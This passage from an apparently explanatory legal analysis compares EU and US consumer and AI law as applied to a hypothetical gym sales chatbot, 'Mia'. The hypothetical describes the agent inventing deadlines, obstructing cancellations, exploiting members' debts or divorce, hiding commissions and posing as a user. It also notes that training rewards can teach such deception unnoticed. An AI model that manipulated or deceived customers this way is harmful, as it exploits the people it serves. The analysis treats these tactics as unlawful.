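The second case is much stronger, but an authority would still have to prove exploitation. If Mia offered every member the same coaching plan in the same words, the chain could argue that the woman's debts did not affect the offer. An authority could probably settle this from the logs, which show what the woman told Mia and how Mia's pitch changed afterwards. The chain could also argue that two missed payments do not amount to over-indebtedness, which is why her message about the debt collectors matters.

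Suppose Mia sold the same contract to the first member, who is recently divorced and worries about money towards the end of the month. Her distress alone would not be enough under Article 5(1)(b), because she is not over-indebted and anyone may be lonely after a divorce. An authority would probably have to use Article 5(1)(a) and prove both that Mia used a forbidden technique and that it appreciably impaired the member's ability to decide.

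### Tactics that nobody designed

The gym chain never told Mia to invent deadlines, but its training score rewarded Mia for keeping members who had asked about cancelling. If inventing deadlines raised that score, training would have made Mia do it more often without anybody at the chain noticing.

The European Commission says that the ban covers systems that pick up manipulative techniques from their training data, or learn deception because it improves performance on the task. A system can also develop the objective of distorting behaviour itself, since the AI Act's definition of an AI system includes implicit objectives.

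The word "purposefully" makes this less certain. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a critique of how EU law treats misleading AI output, takes it to imply "absolute proof of manipulative purpose". The Commission's reading fits the rest of the ban's wording better, because a ban that covers effects would achieve little if every case also required a person who intended to manipulate. Still, a court could hold that software has no purposes. This would matter most for tactics that involve no falsehood, such as making a member feel guilty for leaving. The Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate type and describes them without the word "purposefully", so the ban should apply more easily to a false deadline.

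The Act also exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided that the company has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. A false deadline looks incidental if it appears in one of 100,000 chats, but not if it appears in every third cancellation. A company that wants to rely on the exception needs to look for such patterns. The AI Act lets it provoke manipulative behaviour in a laboratory before launch, but that exemption does not cover tests on real customers.

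### Why disclosure is no defence

Mia could label every message as AI-written and still break Article 5. The ban also applies when people know that something is trying to influence them but cannot control or resist the effect. The European Commission adds that chatbots may distort people's behaviour even with a notice. Most experiments on AI labels support this, finding that the label did not change how persuasive the messages were.

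A notice can still help the company, because the Commission treats it as reducing the risk of deception and is more inclined to find deception without one. But a member who reads the notice may still believe that her discount ends at midnight.

### Fines, dates and enforcement

A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a small chain with a turnover of 20 million euros could be fined up to 1.4 million, compared with 600,000 for failing to disclose that Mia is an AI.

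The bans took effect on 2 February 2025 and also cover systems that were already in use. The rules on fines and on supervision by national authorities followed on 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission, people affected by a banned practice can also ask a national court to stop it.

The 2026 amendment left the wording of Article 5(1)(a) and (b) unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment also expanded the enforcement role of the Commission's AI Office.

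Enforcement has barely begun, and no authority appears to have announced a decision against a manipulative sales agent. A year after the original bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under them, and that responsibility was split among many authorities, sometimes several in one country. In October 2026, Euronews still called a test of the rules the "first" in its headline, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), and that test did not concern selling.

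### Is the harm threshold too high?

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) criticised the harm requirement because harm can build up without any single event being serious enough to count. It also suggested that a cynic might think the Commission cared more about the bans' rhetorical value than their practical effect. The final law partly addresses the first criticism, because its preamble recognises that harm can accumulate over time.

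According to *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), significant harm will probably be hard to prove for chatbots generally. The paper discusses a Belgian man who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. On one reading the ban would cover that chatbot, but the paper finds significant shortcomings in this reading. If the ban's application is open to dispute even after a death, an authority will struggle to show that a sales chat caused someone's financial trouble.

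*Beyond Accuracy* raises the separate problem that a chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false. The European Commission partly addresses this by citing consumer case law under which accurate information can mislead because of how a trader presents it. This case law helps an authority show that a technique is forbidden, but the authority would still have to prove significant harm.

The Commission interprets the bans narrowly because violations of Article 5 interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the AI Act's highest fines. A vague ban with such penalties could also deter harmless personalisation. Manipulation that falls below the AI Act's significant-harm threshold can still be unlawful under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which has no such threshold.

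The new bans on sexual images show that the EU can prohibit an AI practice without a harm requirement. They cover providers whose system is meant to produce the images, or foreseeably does so and lacks adequate safeguards. This approach would be harder to apply to manipulation, because an inspector can recognise a forbidden image by looking at it, but whether a friendly message about a discount is manipulative may depend on facts outside the message. The harm requirement partly makes up for the lack of a clear definition of manipulation.

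Requiring significant harm is reasonable when one customer loses 90 euros, but much harder to defend when the same agent takes 90 euros from each of 10,000 customers. A company has more to gain from taking small sums from many people than from ruining a few, and each victim has little reason to complain. If the Commission is right that each person's loss must be significant for the ban to apply, only consumer law restricts this kind of manipulation.

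## How does EU consumer law limit sales pressure by an agent?

Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), an authority usually has to show only that a sales tactic is likely to change the average consumer's decision. It doesn't have to prove that the tactic caused a loss. Decisions include keeping a product and not using a right to cancel. So if Mia's false deadline persuades a member to stay for three more months, the gym chain can't defend itself by arguing that it sold the member nothing new.

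The European Commission calls the directive a "general safety net". It covers what traders do before, during and after a sale, so it applies to calls and texts as well as websites. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable customer who wanted to cancel asked which period his last bill covered. The company gave him the wrong date, and the mistake cost him about 18 euros. The Court of Justice of the EU held that this was a misleading practice, even though it affected only one customer and was unintentional. A trader therefore cannot defend an agent's false message on the ground that the agent wrote it for only one person.

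### How the directive works

An authority usually starts with the blacklist, an annex listing practices that are unfair in all circumstances. If a practice fits one of its descriptions, the authority doesn't have to show any effect on consumers' decisions.

If the practice isn't on the list, the authority asks whether it is misleading or aggressive. A trader misleads by giving false information or by presenting true information deceptively. A trader also misleads by omitting, hiding or delaying information the average consumer needs, including the commercial purpose of a message when the context doesn't make it clear.

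A practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs the consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means using a position of power over the consumer to pressure her. The directive requires authorities to consider the timing and persistence of the pressure, obstacles to cancelling, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair her judgement.

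The general clause covers practices that the more specific rules do not. It forbids a practice that falls short of "professional diligence" (roughly the skill and honesty that consumers can expect of a trader in that field) and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's behaviour. It is the most flexible rule, but it takes the most work to apply because the authority has to establish both the standard of diligence and the effect on consumers.

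### Deadlines, commissions and late-night texts

Mia's midnight deadline closely matches the blacklisted practice of falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush the consumer. A false statement about a discount is also a misleading action, which requires no intention under the directive, so the chain could not defend itself by arguing that nobody at the company meant to rush anybody.

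A true deadline is harder to challenge. If the chain programmed Mia to withdraw the discount at midnight and never repeat it, the statement would be accurate, and an authority would have to argue that the pressure was aggressive. *Orange Polska* (2019), a case about customers who had to sign a phone contract while the courier waited, gives some support to that argument. The Court of Justice did not think the courier's waiting was enough on its own, but it said that warning customers that delay would mean worse terms was an example of conduct that could make the practice aggressive. A single expiring discount probably isn't aggressive, but five in one evening might be if the customer has said she wants to sleep on it.

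The blacklist also bans traders from answering a consumer's online search query without clearly disclosing any paid advertisement or payment for a higher place in the results. A higher commission per sale can count as such a payment. If a member asks Mia which protein powder to take, the question looks much like a search query, even though it is phrased as conversation. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling, likewise treats offers that a chatbot ranks as subject to EU disclosure rules. The ban fits less well when Mia recommends one powder without being asked, because there is no query and nothing to rank. The authority would then have to argue that Mia should have said that the maker pays the chain for each order, because the average consumer needed to know this.

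The blacklist also forbids a trader to create the false impression that it is not acting for business purposes, or to pose as a consumer. An agent would probably breach this by calling itself an independent fitness adviser or by writing "I take this powder myself". Mia gives the chain's name, so members know that a business is involved. But after fourteen months of friendly texts about training, a member may no longer notice when a message about her sore knee turns into a sales pitch. The duty to make a commercial purpose plain applies to each practice, not just to the first greeting. Hwang and colleagues also found that people tend to suspect an AI of fewer hidden motives than a human seller, which makes it harder for a company to argue that the motive was obvious.

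The list also includes persistent, unwanted messaging by telephone, email or "other remote media", which should include texts. The directive sets no number of messages that counts as persistent. A member who writes "please stop" and hears from Mia again the next morning has a strong case. If the member answers some messages warmly and ignores the rest, the chain will argue that she wanted them.

Mia's use of the customer's file may matter more than the number of sales attempts. If Mia uses the customer's divorce, money worries or late-night habits to decide when to make a pitch, an authority could call the practice aggressive, because the directive mentions both timing and the exploitation of personal misfortune. The chain would reply that ordinary money worries don't impair anyone's judgement, and that argument could well succeed. It would also say that no employee knew about them, but this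 is a weak defence when the facts are in the chain's own records and its own software acted on them.

### Biases and the average consumer

In *Compass Banca* (2024), the Court of Justice kept the benchmark of an attentive and sensible average consumer but held that cognitive biases can impair such a person's decisions. An Italian lender had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance policies, and the Italian consumer authority thought that this framing distorted their choice. The Court held that offering the two products together isn't always unfair. If an authority does find it unfair, it may require the lender to leave a reasonable time between the two signatures, unless a less restrictive measure would do.

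The judgment gives an authority only limited help. Suppose a member complains that 40 euros a month is too much, and Mia answers that it is less than ten euros a week. That is true, and it works because people misjudge small recurring sums. An authority may now cite this bias, but it still has to show that the answer would materially distort the decision of a reasonably attentive person, who can convert a weekly price into a monthly one.

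The remedy may be the more useful part. An authority that found Mia's retention offers unfair could ask for a one-day pause between the offer and the member's acceptance. This would remove most of the pressure created by any deadline, without the authority having to judge Mia's sentences one by one.

### Why the Digital Services Act adds little

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online intermediaries such as social networks and marketplaces. Its Article 25 bans online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, which seems to prohibit this kind of selling.

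Article 25 doesn't cover most selling agents, for two reasons. First, it applies only to online platforms, which are services that store information from their users and spread it to the public. The gym chain's website isn't one because it publishes the chain's own offers. Second, Article 25 excludes practices that the UCPD or EU data protection law covers. A marketplace's own shopping assistant would be on a platform, but this exclusion would usually apply to it because the UCPD covers selling to consumers.

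That leaves Article 25 covering mostly conduct that isn't selling to consumers, or whose classification is disputed. The European Commission has still enforced it. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X 120 million euros under the DSA, partly because X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about whether it had verified an account.

### What authorities have done so far

Enforcement against dark patterns has focused on what consumers see on screen. In January 2023, the European Commission and national authorities reported that they had checked 399 online shops and found at least one of three dark patterns on 148 of them, including fake countdown timers on 42.

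Many cases end with the company promising to change its practices. After talks with the Commission and national authorities, Amazon agreed in 2022 to let European customers cancel Prime subscriptions in two clicks, and paid no fine. National authorities have imposed fines in some other cases. In 2024 the Dutch consumer authority fined Epic Games 1.125 million euros for pressing children to buy items in the game *Fortnite*, partly with misleading countdown timers. In the same year the Polish authority fined Amazon almost 32 million zlotys (about 7 million euros), partly for using a clock to urge customers to order in time for delivery dates that it did not guarantee.

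These sums are small for companies of that size, and none of the cases concerned an AI agent's sales talk. The Italian authority came closest in June 2025, when it opened a case against the Chinese AI company DeepSeek over whether the company warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. The authority closed the case after DeepSeek promised better warnings. No EU authority appears to have fined a trader because its AI agent pressed a customer too hard.

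An inspector could catch Mia only by joining the gym and trying to leave often enough to find a pattern, or by demanding the logs.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) would put the UCPD's substance into a regulation. The Commission wants a regulation partly to replace 27 national versions of the same rules. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog finds a more important reason in the proposal's preamble: the Commission wants to enforce some of these rules itself, which it can do only if they apply directly.

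| | UCPD today | DFA as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative design | No specific rule; authorities use the general tests | Article 10 bans it for every trader with an online interface |
| Blacklist | Only Parliament and Council can extend it | 62 practices, ten of them dark patterns; the Commission could add more dark patterns |
| Vulnerable consumers | Infirmity, age or credulity | Disability, age, credulity, or a grave misfortune or circumstance |
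| Enforcer | National authorities and courts | The same, plus the Commission in the largest cross-border cases |
| Maximum fine in coordinated cross-border cases | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | The same for national authorities; up to 6% of worldwide turnover for the Commission |

Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, attributes the count of 62 to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The ten dark patterns include giving a false impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option seem like the only one. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, adds fake notifications, needlessly complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. The Next Web's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) also mentions pre-ticked extras.

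An agent could easily use several of these in conversation. For example, "Are you sure you want to give up on your health?" presents a refusal as the wrong choice. An agent that answers each request to cancel with another friendly question is trying to make the member reverse her decision. Today an authority would have to prove that such a practice is aggressive or falls short of professional diligence. If the practice were on the blacklist, the authority would only have to show that it happened.

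Article 12 would also limit Mia's use of its files by forbidding traders to target advertising with profiles based on sensitive data, such as health data. That could stop Mia from pitching a coaching plan to members because of diagnoses they have mentioned, but it wouldn't stop Mia from using a member's divorce or late-night habits. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on advertising that exploits vulnerability, but Article 12 leaves it out.

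Article 13 would bar a trader from using profiling to set personalised prices in a way reasonably likely to cause harm if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. Neither article obliges traders to collect more data to find out. A company that prefers not to know could benefit, but Mia's employer would find it hard to claim ignorance, because members tell Mia about their troubles and Mia keeps a record.

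The proposal would also make subscriptions easier to leave. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of experts' comments, Busch praises a rule that a free trial becomes a paid contract only if the consumer expressly confirms this at the end. He criticises its restriction to free trials. If Mia offered the first month for one euro, the chain could avoid the rule.

A breach of any of these new digital rules would automatically be unfair. The Commission could impose the 6% fine only for "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". Under the present rules on cooperation between authorities, these are practices that harm consumers in at least two thirds of the member states, which together have at least two thirds of the EU's population. A gym chain with clubs in four countries would therefore not risk that fine and would still face only national authorities.

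### Is a conversation an "online interface"?

Article 10 would cover deception, manipulation and any other way of designing or operating an online interface that is likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. Whether it would cover Mia's words depends on what counts as an online interface.

The DSA defines an online interface as "any software", including websites, parts of websites and apps. If courts read the DFA in the same way, the chat window is an interface and so, arguably, is the agent behind it. The chain might argue that only the chat window is an interface, and that the sentences in it are content. This distinction makes much less sense for an agent than for a human employee typing into a chat box, because the same software displays the box and writes the sentences, and the chain shaped those sentences when it chose what to reward in training. If a court accepted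 the chain's argument, companies could avoid the rules on dark patterns by putting them in the text instead of the buttons.

A better objection to treating one odd message as "design" is that a remark Mia made once in 100,000 chats is harder to describe as the way a company operates its interface than a regular habit of pressing people who want to cancel. But the re-enacted rules on misleading practices would cover the single remark anyway, as they did in the Hungarian cable case.

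Article 10 is harder to apply to a phone call. Software answers when a member rings the club, but she is using an ordinary telephone line and may have no internet connection, so a court could hold that there is no *online* interface. The same sentence would then fall under Article 10 in a web chat but not on the phone. This would hardly matter for false deadlines, because the existing blacklist item is not limited to interfaces. It would matter for nagging and for shaming people who refuse if the new blacklist items apply only to interfaces, because the authority would again have to prove the effect when these practices occur on the phone.

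Article 29 may narrow the gap. Sibony and colleagues describe it as a ban on any conduct, "including interface design", that undermines compliance with the DFA's digital rules. A chain that removed the pressure from its website but had Mia phone everyone who clicked "cancel" might well breach this ban. However, Article 29 only helps where one of the digital rules applies.

Parliament and the Council could settle most of this by adding "or automated conversations, by any means of communication" to Article 10. There seems to be no good reason why the lawfulness of a tactic should depend on the medium.

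### Can a customer insist on a human?

EU law currently gives consumers no general right to speak to a person. Inside Privacy explains that a chatbot cannot be a trader's only means of contact, because the Court of Justice requires that consumers be able to reach a trader directly, quickly and effectively. A trader can still let its agent handle every chat if it also offers other channels, such as a telephone number and an email address.

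Some sectors have stricter rules. Freshfields, a law firm, points to a right to human intervention before a consumer concludes a distance contract for financial services and, in justified cases, afterwards. Consumers also have this right when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (Wilson), an Irish radio story from July 2026, reported that shoppers would soon be able to ask for a person. The rules it described were probably those for financial services, since Ireland's Department of Finance was implementing them, so the gym's members should not rely on them.

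The European consumer organisation BEUC (2023) asked for a "right to a human interlocutor" well before the DFA proposal. The Commission's consultation of July 2025 listed customer-service chatbots among the problems with digital contracts, according to Lewis Silkin (2025). Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reported that the DFA would ensure access to human customer service.

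How much this right helps will depend on how soon a human must respond, since Mia's human colleagues are available only during office hours. If a call back the next morning were enough, Mia could spend the night trying to persuade a member who had already asked for a human. Lawmakers could require an agent to stop selling once a customer asks for a person, and to hold any offer open until the customer has spoken to one. That would cost a business much less than staffing a desk all night.

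### Objections to the proposal

The companies mainly object that the law already forbids these practices. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association, argued before the proposal that the problems came from weak and inconsistent enforcement, "not from gaps in the law". Apple, Google and TikTok made a similar argument in the consultation, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*.

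This objection is at least half right, since Mia's false deadline has been unlawful for as long as the UCPD has applied, but it doesn't address why enforcement is weak. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the civil-liberties network European Digital Rights (EDRi), accepts that existing law often covers deceptive design, but says it hasn't stopped the practices from spreading because regulators have to prove unfairness through a complex assessment each time. A blacklist shortens that assessment. The Commission also blames poor enforcement, along with legal uncertainty and differences between national approaches, and estimates that the whole package could save consumers up to 13.7 billion euros a year.

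EDRi complains that the proposal leaves consumers to protect themselves. Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, streaks and some AI interactions, and mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered having these features off by default for everybody, but rejected this over concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal finds that reasoning hard to accept, and notes that 58% of the consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. Those respondents aren't a representative sample, so the figure proves little about what most users want. Her comparison with cookie banners is more persuasive, since companies have spent years making that choice a nuisance. She also worries that a company could use the off switch as a defence when the feature is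 manipulative in itself, and asks lawmakers to rule that out.

The critics disagree about vulnerability. Sibony and colleagues, academic lawyers, welcome the new test because it recognises that personal circumstances, not only age or disability, can make anybody vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that being vulnerable is "no longer enough". Financial pressure, exhaustion or loneliness can change how a person responds to a sales pitch, but such a circumstance must now be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment".

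Both have a point, because the text adds a new ground but makes it hard to meet. The gym member's divorce might qualify, but being tired and short of money on the 28th of the month probably would not, even though an agent with her file can detect and use that kind of weakness. A test based on whether the trader used a weakness, however slight, would suit selling agents better than one based on how grave the weakness was. But almost every good salesperson responds to a customer's mood, so this test would need some other limit, such as proof that the trader's system had learned to sell more to people in that state.

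Sibony and colleagues also criticise the title, since the regulation would govern selling in shops as much as online, and they want the Commission to be able to update the entire blacklist. As drafted, the Commission could add only digital practices. If phone agents developed a new pressure tactic that didn't involve a screen, the Commission might need Parliament and Council to legislate again to ban it. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's power might instead be challenged as too broad, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature and a new outright ban could count as one.

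Parliament and Council now have to negotiate the text. The regulation would apply twelve months after it enters into force, and *Digitalregeln* cites a timetable under which all of it would bind traders by 2030 at the latest. Until it applies, authorities will have to judge Mia's messages under the 2005 directive.

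## How do US deception and dark-pattern rules apply to an agent?

If Mia falsely tells an American member that her discount ends at midnight, the FTC has to challenge the message under Section 5 or a narrower law on subscriptions, because there is no federal blacklist of banned practices. Section 5 is a nearly ninety-year-old ban on unfair or deceptive practices. "Dark pattern" is only the FTC's label for designs that it challenges under these older laws.

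Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so consumers have to sue under state consumer protection laws, many of which use similar wording.

### Deception and unfairness

The FTC's 1983 policy statement sets out three elements of deception. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. The FTC judges this from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, or a reasonable member of the group the seller is targeting. The representation, omission or practice must also be material, meaning that it probably affects what the consumer decides. The FTC does not have to prove that the seller intended to deceive or, as a legal outline from the advertisers' association ANA (2025) notes, that there was actual injury.

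A practice can be unfair without being false or misleading, but the FTC has to prove more about the harm. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, the injury must be substantial, must not be outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition, and must be one that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. Congress wrote this test into the FTC Act in 1994.

Section 5 gives the FTC limited power to collect money from violators. The FTC generally can't seek a civil penalty for a first violation, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court ended the FTC's main way of getting refunds through the courts. The FTC can seek both penalties and refunds when a seller breaks the federal law on online subscriptions, so it uses that law whenever it can.

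### The law on subscriptions

Mia's membership renews until she cancels. American lawyers call this a negative option, which *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) defines as any sales term under which the seller treats a customer's silence as acceptance.

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010 sets three requirements for such sales online. The seller must clearly disclose all material terms before taking the customer's billing information, obtain her express informed consent before charging her, and give her a simple way to stop the recurring charges.

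ROSCA covers a membership that Mia sells by web chat, but not one that it sells entirely by phone. The FTC's telemarketing rule requires disclosure and consent for phone sales but, unlike ROSCA, doesn't require a simple way to cancel. It is less clear whether ROSCA covers sales by text, but a court would probably treat the sale as online if the member pays through a link.

The FTC tried to close such gaps in 2024 with its "click-to-cancel" rule, which covered every sales channel and required cancelling to be as easy as signing up. If a customer had signed up online without talking to a live or virtual representative, such as a chatbot, the seller could not make her talk to one to cancel. In July 2025, days before the main provisions were due to take effect, a federal appeals court vacated the rule because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis of its costs and benefits. According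 to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*, the ruling brought back the 1973 version, which covers only "prenotification" plans such as traditional book clubs.

The FTC restarted its negative option rulemaking on 11 March 2026. Its notice contained no draft text, and the agency asked whether a new rule was needed (Regulatory Oversight, 2026). Comments were due by 13 April (Arnall Golden Gregory, *FTC Negative Option Rulemaking Resumes in 2026*, 2026), and no draft rule appears to have followed.

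States and cities have moved faster. Jones Day (2026) counts roughly 30 states with their own laws on automatic renewal, some stricter than the vacated rule. New York City now requires subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

### The main dark-pattern cases

| Company | Design feature | Legal theory | Outcome or stage |
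|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Games (2022) | Confusing buttons in *Fortnite* that caused accidental purchases; locked accounts for people who disputed charges | Unfairness | $245 million for refunds |
| Uber (2025) | Alleged enrolment in Uber One without consent; cancelling could take 23 screens | Deception and ROSCA | Lawsuit filed in April 2025 |
| LA Fitness (2025) | Alleged obstacles to cancelling, such as having to do it by post or in person | Chiefly ROSCA's requirement of simple cancellation | Lawsuit filed in August 2025 |
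| Amazon Prime (2025) | Unclear enrolment at checkout; repeated screens and offers before cancellation | Section 5 and ROSCA | $2.5 billion settlement |
| JustAnswer (2026) | Alleged offer of an answer for $1 or $5 that started a monthly subscription | Deception and ROSCA | Lawsuit filed in January 2026 |

The Amazon case is the most useful for judging Mia. The company reportedly called its cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. Customers had to get through several screens, turn down special offers and confirm their decision more than once, according to International Business Times UK's *FTC Amazon Prime Lawsuit Settlement*. In its complaint, the FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options.

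Before the trial, the judge rejected Amazon's argument that the law was too vague. He also held that two executives would be liable to the extent that Amazon was, because they had known of the alleged problems or been recklessly indifferent to them. Amazon settled on the fourth day of the trial for a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion for customers (Goodwin, 2025). The civil penalty was only the third the FTC had obtained under ROSCA, according to Keller and Heckman (2025).

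Amazon must now show a clear option to decline Prime and let customers cancel by the same method they used to sign up, without unnecessary hurdles. An independent monitor will check compliance, according to Digital Commerce 360. Proskauer expects such terms to shape Amazon's operations for a decade. PBS reported that Amazon maintained it had "always followed the law". Because of the settlement, the jury never decided how many retention offers are too many.

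### A false deadline

The existing theory of deception covers Mia's invented deadline. "This price ends at midnight" is a representation, and it is false if Mia would offer the same price the next day. It is material because it is meant to make the member decide tonight. The FTC's 1983 statement covers both oral and written misrepresentations, so the claim can be deceptive without a countdown timer on a screen. The same applies to a false claim that only two places are left at the lower price.

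But the authority couldn't tell from a single transcript that the deadline was false. As in Europe, it would need a test customer or the chain's logs, which it could search for members who received the same "last chance" twice.

The FTC can also bring a case only if it considers the case to be in the public interest, so it is unlikely to sue over a single message that Mia made up. In the EU, by contrast, the Hungarian cable company broke the law by giving one customer one wrong answer. If Mia used the false deadline only to keep existing members, the FTC might well have to begin with an order to stop. If Mia used it to sell new memberships online, the FTC could add a claim under ROSCA that the customers' consent was not informed.

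### Cancelling by conversation

Suppose Mia answers each request to cancel with another offer. ROSCA's requirement of simple cancellation plainly covers this, but much of the evidence in the Amazon case came from fixed screens. Everyone who tried to cancel Prime by the same route saw the same pages, so an investigator could photograph them and count the clicks.

Mia doesn't follow a fixed sequence of steps when a member asks to cancel. It may let one member cancel immediately, but offer the next a pause, then 10% off, then 25% off, and then ask about her knee.

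The FTC could use the chain's logs to count how many messages members had to send between first asking to leave and leaving, and how many members gave up. This would be a better measure than counting clicks. ROSCA sets no maximum number of messages, so a court would have to decide whether the process was simple. If joining usually took four messages and leaving took fifteen, the chain would struggle to defend the difference.

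A request to cancel is also harder to recognize in a conversation than on a web page. Clicking "End membership" is clearly a request, but a member who says "I think I should cancel" may be asking to cancel or may still be deciding and glad to hear about a pause. The chain can argue that Mia was helping the member decide, and sometimes that will be true. That argument weakens with each further offer Mia makes after the member has said no.

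California's automatic renewal law, as amended from July 2025, has a workable rule for retention offers. A business may make an offer to a customer who phones to cancel, but it must first tell her that she can complete the cancellation at any time by saying she wants to cancel. Once she says so, the business must process the request without further obstruction. For online cancellation, it must keep a "click to cancel" link in view while it makes the offer. The telephone rule suits an agent particularly well because it relies on the customer's words rather than page layout. The FTC could adopt the same approach in any new rule.

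### A recommendation with a commission

If Mia recommends the protein powder without mentioning the chain's commission, the FTC can treat the omission as deceptive.

The FTC's Endorsement Guides, which explain how Section 5 applies to recommendations in advertising, call for disclosure of a connection that might affect how much weight people give an endorsement, unless they would expect the connection anyway. The FTC revised the guides in 2023 to cover endorsers that only appear to be individuals, such as computer-generated influencers, so the gym chain gains little by arguing that Mia is software. It has a better argument that members expect a gym's sales agent to earn money for the gym. Members do expect this when the agent sells a membership, but they may not expect it when the agent recommends another company's powder, especially in reply to a question about a sore knee.

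Older principles on disguised selling are also relevant. The FTC (2016) applied its ordinary deception test to promotional messages that consumers might not recognize as advertising. It has also found deception where a sales representative misrepresented the purpose of the first contact with a customer. A text message presented as a training check-in but sent only to sell powder is much the same.

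If Mia writes "I take this powder myself", the chain may violate a 2024 FTC rule that bans fake consumer testimonials, including those from people who don't exist. A knowing violation can bring civil penalties.

The theory of paid recommendations therefore applies fairly well to agents, because the undisclosed fact is the same on a screen, in a text or on the phone. The disclosure just has to come with the recommendation. It may not help the member much, though, since more than half of the people in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment chose a sponsored book despite the labels.

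### Deception about an AI and deception by an AI

The FTC has brought several cases against AI companies, but most concern what people said *about* a product. DoNotPay, for example, had advertised a "robot lawyer". In 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold conversational AI for customer service and sales. According to PPC Land (2026), that case was over claims about how well the product worked. The alleged victims were the businesses and entrepreneurs who bought it, not the people its agents might phone. Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, says the FTC's earlier AI cases also involved deceptive claims about the use of AI.

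When Mia invents a deadline, the deception comes from the AI, and the chain could be liable for what Mia told the member even if its advertising described Mia accurately. By contrast, a vendor that falsely promises gyms a 40% rise in sales deceives the gyms, even if its agent never misleads a customer.

The FTC's case against Rytr, which offers an AI writing tool, came closer to deception by an AI. The FTC objected that the tool could produce detailed product reviews with invented facts, which users might post to deceive shoppers. But the FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, and PPC Land reports that it now presents that decision as evidence of restraint towards AI innovation. No FTC order appears to address an AI agent's own sales pitch to a consumer.

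The FTC's largest current AI inquiry concerns Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported in October that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations at the two companies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand is 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is asking the familiar question of whether a company described its product truthfully. Neither report suggests that the agency is examining how AI agents sell.

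### Hidden aims

The July 2026 draft policy statement in which the FTC attacked Colorado's AI law could connect the two kinds of deception. Inside Privacy (2026) explains the draft's theory that consumers expect AI systems to aim for accurate and useful answers, so a company may deceive them if it designs a system to pursue some other aim without disclosing that. Ordinary mistakes caused by the technology's limits generally do not raise the same concern.

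The FTC wrote mostly about ideology, but Reed Smith notes that it also listed profit among the possible motives for steering an AI's answers. Mia's training score is clearly a hidden aim.

Still, members expect a gym's agent to favour the gym, so the theory is weaker against the chain than against a general-purpose assistant that secretly promotes a partner's products. It would be much stronger against the chain if Mia said "I'm only here to find the plan that suits you best", because the way the chain trained Mia contradicts that claim about its purpose.

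Disclosure could cure the problem, but a line in the terms of service would not be enough. The disclosure would have to make clear that the company is "prioritizing objectives different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect", in the words of the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) objects that the draft gives companies little practical guidance. It also points out that AI companies warn users about errors, so the FTC may have no false promise of accuracy to challenge. This argument works well against a claim that a chatbot was wrong but poorly against a claim about hidden steering, because a warning about mistakes doesn't tell users that the system is trying to sell them something.

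### Personal discounts

A second FTC proposal, from 19 August 2026, would make the chain reveal how Mia chooses each member's discount. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) explains that the proposal covers individual discounts and coupons as well as prices. A business would have to disclose that an offer is personalised, what the personalisation is based on and which types of data were used, or risk a case under Section 5.

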